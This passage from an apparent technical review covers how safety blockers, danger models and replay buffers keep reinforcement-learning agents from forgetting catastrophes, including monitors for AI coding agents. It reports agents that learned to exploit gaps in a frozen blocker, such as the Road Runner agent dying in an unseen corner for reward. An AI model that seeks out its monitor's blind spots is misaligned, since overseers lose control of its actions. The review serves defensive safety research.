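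Once the model stops cheating, its latest answers no longer include examples of cheating. To reduce forgetting, Damani and colleagues draw half of the model's answers in each discriminator batch from recent training and half from an approximately uniform sample of all its earlier answers that passed the check.

They did not run a comparison without the historical answers. Their comparisons vary the penalty for departing from the starting model, the discriminator's input features, and the way the two rewards combine. Training the discriminator only while its accuracy on the latest answers is below 80 percent may also have limited forgetting.

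The run was also short. One pass through 15,000 puzzles at 128 per step takes about 117 steps, so fewer than 90 remained after the rise in cheating. That left little time for a discriminator to forget and for cheating to return.

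## Replay buffers that keep failures

Intrinsic fear and constraint memory replay both protect a danger model by storing old examples of danger in a buffer. The designer must decide what to put in the buffer, what to delete when it is full, how often to sample failures from it, and which model to train on them. A good choice on one of these doesn't make up for a bad choice on another. For example, a danger model can forget failures that are never deleted from the buffer if it trains on them too rarely.

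### What to store

Designers usually store the steps before a failure as well as the failure itself. The fear model's danger buffer does this and gives them all the same label. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes a more detailed record, in which each state is stored with the number of steps until the next unsafe state, up to a fixed limit.

The idea also works outside robotics. In *Self-ReSET* (2026), a separate classifier monitors a language model's reasoning as the model writes it. If the classifier labels the reasoning unsafe twice in a row, the method stores the unsafe beginning so the model can later practice recovering from it.

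Designers can also add examples before training starts. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj and colleagues put 1,000 labeled steps into the replay buffer of an agent that drives a simulated car through a maze with traps. They labeled a step unsafe if the car was in a trap. Catastrophe came only after many steps in traps, so the labels also covered the dangerous steps before it. Every method they tested then had fewer failures during training, and their own improved the most. But the examples shared a buffer with all other experience, so they made up less of it as training went on. The experiment shows that early examples help a critic get started, but not how long the critic retains what it learned from them.

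A replay buffer can't preserve examples of actions the agent never took, however long it keeps its data. For example, the cautious data in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* lacks risky actions.

### What to delete

A first-in, first-out buffer deletes the oldest step regardless of what it contains. *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (Isele and Cosgun, 2018) compared this rule with four alternatives for agents that learn several tasks. One favors surprising steps, and another favors steps that led to high reward. The other two keep either a sample that matches everything the agent has experienced or one that covers the possible states as evenly as possible.

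A rule that favors high reward would delete falls from the roof early, because the robot gets no more reward after a fall. Favoring surprise would instead keep the falls, at least those that happened while the value network still predicted that the robot would stay up.

To match the whole history, Isele and Cosgun use reservoir sampling. The agent gives each new step a random number and keeps the N steps with the highest numbers. After t steps, every step has the same chance of still being in the buffer, whether it is old or new:

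$$P(\text{still stored}) = \frac{N}{t}$$

Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of all steps so far, so it doesn't delete falls just because they are old. But the number of falls in the buffer shrinks as safe steps accumulate. If a robot falls 500 times early on and the buffer holds 1 million steps, about five of those falls remain after 100 million steps. After a billion steps, there is a 61 percent chance that none remain.

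Covering states evenly is more promising for rare dangers. The agent would delete steps from the crowded positions far from the rim and keep most of its few visits to the rim. *Map-based Experience Replay* (2023) reports that matching the whole history worked best in all of Isele and Cosgun's multitask experiments except those where tasks with little training mattered more. In those, coverage did best. A rare danger resembles such a task, because the agent has little data on it and needs to handle it well. But coverage requires a measure of how similar two states are, which is easy to define for positions on a roof and hard for camera images.

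Storing failures in a separate buffer keeps safe steps from pushing them out. Even if the buffer deletes its oldest entries first, it deletes one only when a new failure arrives, so its contents stay fixed when failures stop. Common failures can still push out rare ones, though. If the robot starts slipping on wet moss every day, those slips can replace the only record of a fall through a skylight. Reserving part of the buffer for each type of failure would prevent this, if the designers can tell the types apart.

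Some researchers have deliberately deleted old failures. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) trained the agent's policy and value networks from a large buffer but trained its safety critic from a small one that held trajectories from the latest policy. They worried that old data would make the agent too cautious. Suppose the robot moves at random early in training and often wanders from position 3 to the rim and falls. The old data then make position 3 look dangerous, although a careful robot could work there indefinitely. Srinivasan and colleagues write that recent data gave better estimates of the failure probability in practice. The method in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* also discards samples from older policies.

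Other parts of the design gave Srinivasan and colleagues' critic some protection against forgetting. While the critic was being trained, the agent chose actions with risk scores just below the permitted limit, which kept borderline examples in the data. In their published algorithm, the critic then stops learning before the agent starts its real task. In one such task, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk faster and fell about 5 percent of the time, roughly a third as often as without the critic.

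The case for deleting old failure records is stronger when the danger model predicts further ahead. A record that the robot slipped at position 1 stays correct as long as the roof and the robot stay the same. But if the robot fell 20 steps after leaving position 3, the fall depended as much on the policy at the time as on the position, so the record may no longer be accurate once the policy changes.

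### How often to sample failures

The sampling rule decides how much a stored failure contributes to training. Suppose again that the robot falls 500 times in its first million steps and never after that. The main buffer holds 1 million steps, each batch has 32, and the separate failure buffer has room for all 500 falls. After 100 million steps, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Falls still stored | Falls in training |
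|---|---|---|
| First-in, first-out buffer | 0 | None |
| Uniform sample of all history | About 5 | 1 in about 6,250 batches |
| First-in, first-out, with priority by prediction error | 0 | None |
| Separate buffers, half of each batch from failures | 500 | 16 in every batch |

Replaying examples with large prediction errors more often could help if the falls were still in the buffer, because a network makes large errors on falls it has forgotten. But such buffers usually update an example's recorded error only when they sample that example. A fall that the network once predicted well therefore keeps its low priority while the network forgets it, until the buffer happens to sample it again and updates the error.

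A fixed ratio doesn't depend on the error or the current accident rate. It also helps when successes are rare. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt Using Minimal Data?* (2026), a robot succeeds on 2 to 5 percent of its early attempts. A separate buffer stores these successes and supplies 20 percent of each batch so that failures do not dominate training.

### A two-buffer critic for a walking robot

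Siwei Ju, Jan Peters and Oleg Arenz use the two-buffer design in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. Their safety critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will fail within the next H steps. One buffer stores states followed by H safe steps, and the other stores states that led to a failure within H steps. Each training batch takes 20 percent of its examples from the safe buffer and 80 percent from the unsafe one.

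An unsafe example n steps before the failure has a weight of 0.95ⁿ, because earlier labels are less reliable. At 25 steps, the weight is 0.28. The method trains five critics and relies on the most pessimistic 40 percent of their predictions. If the predicted safety is too low, the method changes the robot's action, but only as much as necessary.

Ju and colleagues separate the buffers so that the critic doesn't forget failures once they become rare. They describe the unsafe buffer as a long-term memory that should keep the critic calibrated and help it miss fewer dangers.

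They tested the robot with random errors in its actions and with sudden pushes, on flat and uneven ground. Their method had the highest success rates overall, ahead of the same learning algorithm without a safety critic or with an earlier type of learned safety filter. Without a critic, the success rate fell sharply even when action errors were infrequent.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the buffers. The ablation in the main text varies only the prediction horizon, with H set to 1, 10, 25 or 50. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise, although the appendix lists the setting as 5. The appendix also compares critics that score states alone with critics that score states and actions, and compares the method with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor that divides each run into safe, ambiguous and unsafe parts.

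| Measure, under pushes | New critic, flat | SafeFall, flat | New critic, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes predicted as safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted as unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Average warning before failure, in steps | 30 | 12 | 25 | 17 |

The new critic missed fewer dangers and raised more false alarms. Training on batches with 80 percent unsafe examples would have this effect, but so would relying on pessimistic predictions, and the two predictors also differ in their labels. The figures need some caution because the error rates in the table imply an accuracy above 90 percent for the new critic on flat ground, but Ju and colleagues report 62 percent.

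The training may also have been a weak test of the memory. The simulator varied the robot's mass and friction, delayed its actions and pushed it, so even a good policy probably kept producing some failures. Ju and colleagues give no size or deletion rule for the unsafe buffer, so readers can't tell how long an old failure stayed in it.

A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical critics, one from separate buffers and one from a single mixed buffer, and regularly check how each rates a fixed set of early failures. If only the mixed-buffer critic drifted toward rating them "safe", the separate buffers would explain the difference.

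### Which model to train on failures

When Lipton and colleagues replayed extra catastrophes to the Q-network instead of adding a fear model, the agent did not improve. They don't report the sampling rate or the results, so this is weak evidence against oversampling in general. Still, there are two good reasons to expect a labeled danger zone to work better.

One reason is that Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best available action next. In the hill game Adventure Seeker, replaying a fall lowers the value of moving right when the player is beside the drop, but not the value of being there, because the player could still move left. The previous step to the right therefore keeps its high value, and only the last move before the fall loses value. A neural network can easily smooth over such a narrow dip while it learns that higher positions earn more reward. A fear model with a radius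 of five steps penalizes each of the last five steps before the fall.

The other reason is that a danger label of 1 stays 1 in the buffer whatever the network has forgotten, whereas a Q-learning target changes with the network. When the agent replays an old step that ends near the edge, it calculates the target from its current estimate for that position. If the network has forgotten that the position is risky, replaying the step reinforces the error. Only the final step has a fixed target, because there is no future to estimate after it. Safety critics that train like Q-functions, such as Srinivasan and colleagues', also have moving targets, while Ju and colleagues' critic uses fixed labels.

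Old experience can also be a poor guide for the policy. Novati and Koumoutsakos (2019), in *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay*, compare the probability of each stored action under the current policy with its probability under the policy that took it:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}$$

Here π is the current policy and μ is the old one. If ρ is above a limit c or below 1/c, the method ignores the step's gradients for the policy and value networks. c starts at 5 and moves toward 1 during training. The method earned more reward than ordinary and prioritized replay on simulated robot tasks.

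The same rule would discard the falls that a safe robot most needs to remember. Suppose the old policy stepped out to the rim with probability 0.5 and the current one does so with probability 0.01. Then ρ is 0.02, far below 1/5, so the agent skips the step. This makes sense for a policy that needs accurate estimates of its own future reward, but much less sense for a danger model, which must also evaluate actions that the policy has stopped taking. It is therefore sensible to train the policy mainly on recent data and the danger model on stored failures. If the policy itself has to learn from a failure, the agent can restart from the stored situation and try something new, as *Self-ReSET* does with unsafe reasoning.

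### Replay that changes the odds

Oversampling bad outcomes changes what an agent learns even if it never forgets anything. Szlak and Shamir (2021) used this effect on purpose in *Replay For Safety*. Half of their agent's updates used new experience and half used replay. The agent mostly replayed actions with highly variable rewards, and almost always replayed their worst outcomes.

They tested biased replay with lookup tables in two small grid worlds. In one, the short route to the goal included moves that added 100 points with probability 0.6 and subtracted 100 with probability 0.4. These moves gained 20 points on average, and ordinary Q-learning took the short route. If half of the updates for such a move come from real experience and half replay its worst outcome, the apparent chance of a loss rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the average gain of 20 becomes an average loss of 40. The agent with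 biased replay took a longer route around these moves. In the other world, moves sometimes went in a random direction, and the agent learned to walk farther from a cliff.

Szlak and Shamir proved that Q-learning still converges if the replay probabilities settle and the agent keeps trying every action, but it converges to the solution of the distorted problem. Designers may want this if they prefer caution to reward. If a danger model's output should be a probability, however, the distortion is an error they need to correct.

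### Correcting the danger score

Let r be the true probability that a state s is dangerous, and q the score a danger model learns from rebalanced batches. Let p be the share of dangerous examples in the original data and b their share in each batch. Finally, let f_D(s) and f_S(s) be the frequency of state s among the dangerous and the safe examples. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{f_D(s)}{f_S(s)}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{f_D(s)}{f_S(s)}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}$$

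Dividing one equation by the other removes the frequencies:

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If half of each batch is dangerous, the middle factor is 1, and training inflates the odds of danger by (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.001, this is a factor of 999. A true risk of 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, then becomes odds of about 10 to 1, which is a score of about 91 percent. With 80 percent dangerous examples, as in the walking robot's batches, the score would be about 98 percent before counting the lower weights on early labels.

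The distortion also grows as dangerous examples become rarer. With half-and-half batches, the same 1 percent risk gets a score of 8 percent if p is 0.1, 50 percent if p is 0.01, and 91 percent if p is 0.001. Sampling in proportion to prediction error distorts less. Without a correction, it replaces the odds with their square root, so a 1 percent risk gets a score of about 9 percent. Prioritized buffers usually include weights that correct for this.

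For half-and-half batches, the corrected probability is

$$r=\frac{p\,q}{p\,q+(1-p)(1-q)}$$

The value of p has to be the dangerous share of all the experience that filled the buffers. Suppose the robot has visited the rim 1,000 times and fallen within ten steps on 96 of those visits. It has also taken 100,000 safe steps elsewhere. With half-and-half batches, a perfectly trained model gives the rim a score of 99.1 percent. Setting p to 96 in 101,000 corrects the score to the true 9.6 percent. If the designers instead used the robot's current accident rate, and that rate were zero, the formula would give the rim a score of zero.

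This correction assumes that each buffer is a fair sample of its own kind of experience. If the safe buffer no longer contains the 904 harmless visits to the rim, no formula can recover the 9.6 percent, because no record of a safe visit there remains.

Designers can instead correct the loss during training, by multiplying each dangerous example's loss by p/b and each safe one's by (1 − p)/(1 − b). For p = 0.001 and half-and-half batches, these factors are 0.002 and 1.998. The network's scores are then probabilities, but each safe example counts 999 times as much as each dangerous one when the network's shared weights are updated. The failures still appear in every batch but have little influence, so much of the separate buffer's protection is lost. Correcting the score after training keeps the failures' full influence.

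A blocker can work well with uncorrected scores if its designers set the threshold by testing on realistic data, because the distortion inflates the scores but preserves their order. Reward penalties and thresholds meant to represent probabilities do need corrected scores, because they depend on the scores' actual size.

### Overfitting to a few failures

A fixed ratio can also make a model train on the same few failures far too often. In Adventure Seeker, the fear model may have had only about 70 stored danger states. With 16 of them in every batch, the model would train on each one about 230,000 times in a million updates, compared with only 16 times for each state in a safe buffer of 1 million.

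With so few examples, a large network can memorize them. If all the roof robot's falls happened on rainy mornings, the model may learn to recognize wet moss in dim light instead of the edge. It then scores every stored fall correctly but misses the same drop in sunshine. The formula for correcting probabilities doesn't help, because the model has learned the wrong feature.

Seventy danger states from 14 falls are closer to 14 independent examples than to 70, because neighboring states within a fall look almost alike. To check for memorization, designers should therefore hold out whole falls instead of random states. Otherwise the test set contains near copies of the training data, and a model that has memorized the training data gets an excellent score.

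Including a smaller share of failures in each batch reduces the repetition but also weakens rehearsal. Designers can also limit how sharply the score changes between similar states, as Ju and colleagues do by penalizing the critic's sensitivity to its input. This discourages the critic from drawing a tight boundary around each stored failure, but it can't make up for kinds of failure missing from the buffer.

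## Human blocking decisions turned into a classifier

A danger buffer can store a real failure only after the agent has caused one. Saunders and colleagues wanted to prevent even the first catastrophe, so they got their danger examples from a person who stopped the agent just before each catastrophe. They then trained a classifier, called the blocker, to copy the person's decisions, and it permanently replaced the person.

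### How the scheme works

The agent plays a slowed-down game while a person watches every frame. Each step has three parts:

1. The agent proposes an action, which the person sees before it takes effect.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its normal reward.
3. The software stores the state, the proposed action and a label for whether the person blocked it.

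Two of the researchers watched the agent for about 4.5 hours per game. They then paused the game and trained the blocker, a neural network that takes the screen image and the proposed action as input. The game then ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours with the blocker in place of the researchers.

The researchers chose the blocker's threshold to avoid false negatives. They started with a threshold so low that the blocker also stopped many harmless actions, then raised it until the agent could learn the game.

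The blocker also needs a safe replacement for each action it blocks. In Pong it always moved the paddle up, and in Space Invaders it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again, and the blocker always allowed the action with the lowest danger score so that the agent had at least one option.

This approach works only if the agent can still avoid the catastrophe at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes of this type. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier, and blocking the final move doesn't help.

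### Why the agent's forgetting does no harm

With a blocker in place, a catastrophe happens only if the agent attempts one and the blocker misses it:

$$\text{catastrophe rate} = \text{attempt rate} \times \text{miss rate}$$

If the agent attempts a catastrophe once every 100,000 frames and the blocker misses 1 percent of attempts, one catastrophe occurs every 10 million frames. If the agent then forgets what it has learned and attempts one every 166 frames, the rate rises to one every 16,600 frames. A blocker that never missed an attempt would prevent all of these catastrophes, even if the agent forgot everything it had learned.

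The blocker's weights are fixed, so it always classifies a given state and action the same way. An agent that relapses is also likely to repeat mistakes from its early training, when the person was labeling.

Each blocked attempt also brings a penalty, which reminds the agent of the danger without an accident. But the blocker has to keep checking the agent's actions, however well the agent behaves.

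### Results in the three games

The agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. They improved faster and earned more reward than the agents that only received penalties.

The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on. Saunders and colleagues applied it to A3C agents with other network designs and settings, to a variant of the deep Q-network, and to an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents could still master the game. Including an agent trained to enter the zone made this a demanding test of reliability, but the concept was easy to learn because the zone is a fixed strip of the screen.

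Road Runner, in which the player is a bird chased by a coyote, was harder. The final blocker reduced deaths on the first level by a factor of 50, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. At that rate, the agent would still die 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

### A gap in coverage

An earlier blocker failed to stop the Road Runner agent from dying for extra points in the corner of the screen. Dying at the right moment sends the player back to part of the first level, where this agent scored more than on the second. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but late in training the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The bird looks different there than elsewhere on the screen, which may be why the blocker missed it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

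The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames the blocker had trained on, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The blocker was frozen when the deaths increased, so the failure came from a gap in its coverage, not from forgetting. Keeping old examples for longer would not have helped, but better labels did.

The failure also shows that the formula above is reliable only if the miss rate is stable. An agent that earns reward from catastrophes the blocker misses learns to attempt them where the blocker is wrong. A blocker that misses only 1 percent of dangerous situations can then miss nearly every attempt.

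Testing on held-out examples gives limited protection against this. Even if a blocker stops all 30 held-out catastrophes, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10 percent, and that estimate assumes future attempts resemble the test examples.

### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labor with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

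Here t_human is the time per label, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N_cat is the number of catastrophes required in the blocker's training data. In Pong, each label took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the blocker trained on 120 of them. The total labeling time is 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ was around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples would then take 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of continuous work, or 333 eight-hour working days.

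It is therefore best to train a blocker early, while the agent still makes many mistakes. In Pong, the person finished labeling after about 20,000 observations, and the agent learned to avoid the zone only after about 200,000 frames. Labeling can take more human time if the agent learns faster, because its mistakes stop sooner, and it takes more time from the start if the agent has already been trained to be careful.

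In Space Invaders, the agent's avoidance interfered with labeling almost at once. The player's shots can damage three defensive barriers, and the agent starts on the left. After the person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, so the person had little to label at the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that labeling would take 70 hours. They fixed this by starting some episodes in the center or on the right.

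*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a more extreme case. A person stops a simulated moon lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped can succeed by never approaching the ground, and an agent trained with one existing method learned to do this. Such an agent also stops producing examples of dangerous landings. The agents in the three Atari games had the game's own reward to draw them back. Pronovost and colleagues instead keep the lander agent on task by penalizing departures from an earlier policy.

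Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used the same labor formula. They hid the penalties for catastrophes from the agent during the labeling phase to slow its learning about danger, and they sometimes started it near an obstacle. At about 0.1 seconds per label, labeling took 3 hours for the simpler tasks and 5 hours for a four-legged robot.

Neither trick helps much when the agent needs a long time to reach the danger. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge it can fall from. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a human would need two and a half years to watch all the frames.

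### Freezing or retraining the blocker

Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back to label more data when the agent's behavior shifts, but such a session would contain little danger. By the labor formula, a person who watched the experienced Pong agent for another 20,000 observations would see an average of 0.2 attempted catastrophes and would have an 82 percent chance of seeing none.

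The designers then have three options:

| Option | Known dangers | New dangers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the blocker | Keeps what it learned | Recognizes only those similar to old ones | Gaps remain until someone finds them |
| Retrain on new data only | May forget them | Can learn them if they appear in the new data | New data may contain no danger at all |
| Retrain on old and new data | Keeps rehearsing them | Can learn them if they appear in the new data | Old labels may be wrong or outdated |

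Retraining on new data alone is the worst choice for Pong. If the agent attempts no catastrophic actions in the new session, the blocker can fit the data perfectly by scoring every action as safe. It would then fail to stop the agent the next time it attempted a catastrophic action.

Retraining on the old data along with the new keeps the 120 original catastrophes in the training set, but their share shrinks. The Pong blocker trained on batches of 400 examples, which at first contained 2.4 catastrophes on average. After ten more sessions with the experienced agent, only about one batch in four or five would contain a catastrophe. Giving the dangerous and safe examples equal total weight, as the researchers did in the other two games, would offset the shrinking share.

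The designers also need to decide who labels the new data. If the blocker's decisions serve as labels, every catastrophic action it misses is labeled safe unless someone checks the outcome, and retraining then reinforces the mistake. When it blocks an action, nobody observes what would have happened.

As a cautious compromise, designers can run the frozen blocker alongside the retrained one and stop any action that either flags. A dangerous action then gets through only if both miss it. This causes more false alarms, up to 4 percent of safe actions if each blocker wrongly stops 2 percent. Designers can also refuse to install a new blocker until it stops every stored catastrophe that the old one stopped. Retraining can shift all the scores, so they should choose the threshold again before this test.

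### Recent evidence on retraining

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (November 2026) has the most direct comparison of a frozen danger model with one that keeps learning. It tested monitors that predict when a robot is about to fail, using recorded runs of robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. After an unannounced change of task or policy version, the learning monitor ranked failures better than the frozen one. It also did better than a monitor fully reset at the change, which suggests that earlier learning was still useful, although the paper calls this comparison exploratory.

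When nothing changed, the learning monitor did slightly worse than the frozen one, with an average score of 0.56 against 0.62 on the first task. In simulation, it ranked below the frozen monitor on four of five sets of tasks before the first change. The monitor also received a label after every episode and only watched the agent, so the results may overstate how well a blocker that interrupts the agent would do.

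Two related systems for robot arms show a larger difference, but the comparison is less clean. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on past interventions and then kept it fixed. The model takes over from the robot's policy when progress stalls. People controlled the robot on 14.6 percent of training steps, compared with 34.3 percent under an established method without the model. But the model detects stalled progress rather than danger, so it could miss a roof robot that is making good progress while walking toward the rim.

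*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed model with one that keeps learning during training. People controlled the robot on 0.77 percent of steps, compared with 18.84 percent for the fixed version on the same tasks. The new system also has a controller that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. Success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers removed this controller, so continued learning may account for only part of the improvement.

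Lin and colleagues also let the policy act without automated help for short periods, so that the intervention model would keep reflecting what the policy could do alone. A person could still take over during these periods. Suspending a catastrophe blocker in the same way would leave the agent without the blocker's protection.

### Retraining on stored human decisions

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show how a store of human actions can help a retrained model and where it falls short. Their network Q scores how likely an expert would be to step in. For each stored state s with expert action a_h, the method asks what the current policy would do there, a_r, and minimizes the average of

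$$\big(Q(s,a_h)+1\big)^2 + f\,\big(Q(s,a_r)-1\big)^2$$

where f is 1 if the two actions differ by more than a set tolerance and 0 otherwise. A second loss spreads the scores to earlier states, so the agent can ask for help in advance.

Suppose an expert roofer stayed put at position 2, where the robot's policy would step outward. The network learns a score of +1 for the outward step. Once the policy also stays put, f is 0 and the outward step no longer gets a +1 label, so its score can drift even though the state is still in the store. If the policy later shifts back toward the rim, comparing it with the stored expert action produces the +1 label again without the robot having to move. The model can therefore relearn the danger without an accident, but only in states where the expert has acted, and only if it retrains before the robot reaches them.

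Cai and colleagues use the scores to decide when to ask for help, so they want the scores to fall as the agent improves. Falling scores would be a weakness in a blocker. In a driving simulator, their agent reached 82 percent success after 2,000 steps of expert involvement, compared with 58 percent for a method that asks when it is uncertain. A trained network played the expert, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method copies real people.

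Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, retrained a failure predictor after every episode on random batches from all stored expert and robot data. Their system stops the robot after several low scores in a row and asks a person whether the robot would have failed. The required number of low scores goes up if the person says no, and goes down if the person catches a failure the predictor missed. A long series of false alarms can therefore make the system less protective even if the network has forgotten nothing.

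### When "not blocked" does not mean "safe"

People don't step in every time something is dangerous. *MILE* (2025) models a person who intervenes only when their own action would be better than the one they expect from the robot by a considerable margin, which depends on the effort of intervening. Someone who has watched the roof robot back away from the rim many times may expect it to do so again and leave it alone. The same position then has the label "blocked" in early data and "allowed" in later data, although the drop is just as deep. In the Atari scheme, the person saw the proposed action first, so they didn't have to guess what the agent would do, but intervening still took effort.

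People can also stop paying close attention to what they approve. By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks users for approval before it runs commands or changes files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue. A classifier trained on such approvals would learn partly from decisions made with little thought. Both problems are reasons to value labels from early, attentive oversight more than those from a long, uneventful period.

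In auto mode, a classifier takes over much of this work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the classifier reviews each action before it runs and looks for destructive ones, such as mass file deletion.

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a similar blocker for AI agents, a small language model fine-tuned on 273 examples of actions to block or allow. Fixed rules run first and always block certain tools and dangerous commands. Further training doesn't change these rules, so they work well for any danger that designers can describe exactly. The system also logs each block as a training signal for another of its layers. A log containing only blocks would be poor data for retraining the blocker, because it omits every danger the blocker missed.

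*StepSafe* (2026) instead trains a monitor for AI agents on recorded runs. The monitor goes through each run action by action and has to step in while it can still prevent the harm. The recordings don't change when agents become more careful, so the share of dangerous examples doesn't shrink. But they can't include harmful behavior that appears only in later agents.

### Earlier successors to the scheme

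Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to get a good blocker from fewer labels. Their agent learned a model of its environment and planned with it, which produced more varied training data than an ordinary agent did. In a small grid world where the agent must stay out of the water, they measured each blocker's accuracy and its recall, the share of dangerous actions it stopped:

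| Labeled steps | Accuracy, planning agent's data | Accuracy, ordinary agent's data | Recall, planning agent's data | Recall, ordinary agent's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 57% | 100% | 98% |
| 750 | 85% | 55% | 92% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 78% | 100% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

The planning agent's data mainly reduced false alarms. With blockers trained on 1,000 steps, the planning agent had 22 catastrophes and the ordinary agent had 157. Without blockers they had 100 and 188, so much of the difference came from the agents. The planning agent had those 22 catastrophes even though its blocker had stopped every dangerous action in the test set, which suggests that the test set did not cover everything the agent later tried.

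Xu and colleagues extended the scheme to catastrophes that an agent can't avoid at the last moment. In one of their tasks, a puck moves at up to 0.025 per step but can slow down by only 0.002 per step, so it needs about 13 steps to stop from top speed. Their method uses a learned model to predict the next several steps, and four blockers score each one. If the average score at any step is too high, a planner replaces the current action. This nearly eliminated catastrophes in the puck tasks. The original scheme, with the same blockers but no lookahead, worked well only when the puck could stop immediately.

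They also split the replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts to reduce forgetting. They say this split is why even the original scheme had far fewer catastrophes than an unprotected agent. But that scheme also had blockers and penalties, so the comparison doesn't show how much the split contributed.

*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) addresses how to choose a safe replacement action. The agent permanently stores every action that brought it from danger back to safety. When it is in danger again, it reuses the stored action with the highest reward from similar situations. Adding this to a constrained learning method cut failures during training by more than half in a navigation task but made no difference when a robot hand had to turn a pen without dropping it. The method detects danger from sensors and needs no human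 labels, but someone has to define in advance which sensor readings count as dangerous.

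## Finding danger examples the agent no longer produces

Retraining a blocker or another danger model requires new examples of danger, and a well-protected agent produces hardly any. Even when the roof robot tries to step out to the rim and a blocker stops it, the data include the attempt but not what would have happened next.

### When new data contradict old data

A danger model can train on a blocked step only if the step has a label, and both obvious labels cause problems. Labeling the step "dangerous" because the blocker stopped it teaches the retrained model to copy the old one, including its false alarms. Labeling it "safe" because no fall followed teaches the model that the rim is harmless.

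Suppose the robot went to the rim 1,000 times before it had a blocker and fell within ten steps on 96 of those visits. Since then it has tried to step out 9,000 times, and the blocker has stopped every attempt. If the software records these attempts as "no fall", the full record has 96 falls in 10,000 entries. A model that fits this record perfectly estimates the risk at 0.96 percent instead of 9.6 percent.

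A larger buffer or more rehearsal would not help here, because the record still contains every fall and the model has learned the record correctly. Designers can distinguish this problem from forgetting by training a new network on the whole record. The new network will recognize a danger that the old one had forgotten, but it will repeat an error that comes from the labels.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two probabilities of harm for a case x. The first, f(x), is the probability when no risk score guides decisions, and the second, g(x; ρ), is the probability when a risk score ρ guides them. Designers need f to decide when to intervene, but data collected under protection give them g. For a step out to the rim, f is 9.6 percent and g is zero.

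A robot's designers can avoid the false label by storing the action the robot actually carried out, which was to stay at position 2. The record is then correct, although it adds no new information about the rim. Avoiding false labels is harder for hospitals, because their records may not show that a risk score prompted a treatment.

### Risk scores in hospitals

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. The record then shows all the warning signs but no dangerous drop in blood pressure. A model that retrains on many such records learns to underestimate how serious the warning signs are.

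Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Lenert, Matheny and Walsh with describing such scores as victims of their own success. The more doctors act on a score, the more biased its next version becomes.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated the damage in a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. An earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives the details. For the retraining test, the researchers divided one hospital's records into ten equal periods. They trained a model on one period to predict death and simulated its use in the next. They changed a share of the correctly predicted deaths to "survived", as if doctors had acted on the warning. They then retrained the model with the changed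 labels and repeated the process.

At the lowest rate they tested, doctors averted 5 percent of the correctly predicted deaths. One round of retraining had these effects:

| Measure | Model with no influence on care | 5 percent of predicted deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a random death above a random survivor | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.38 | 0.32 |
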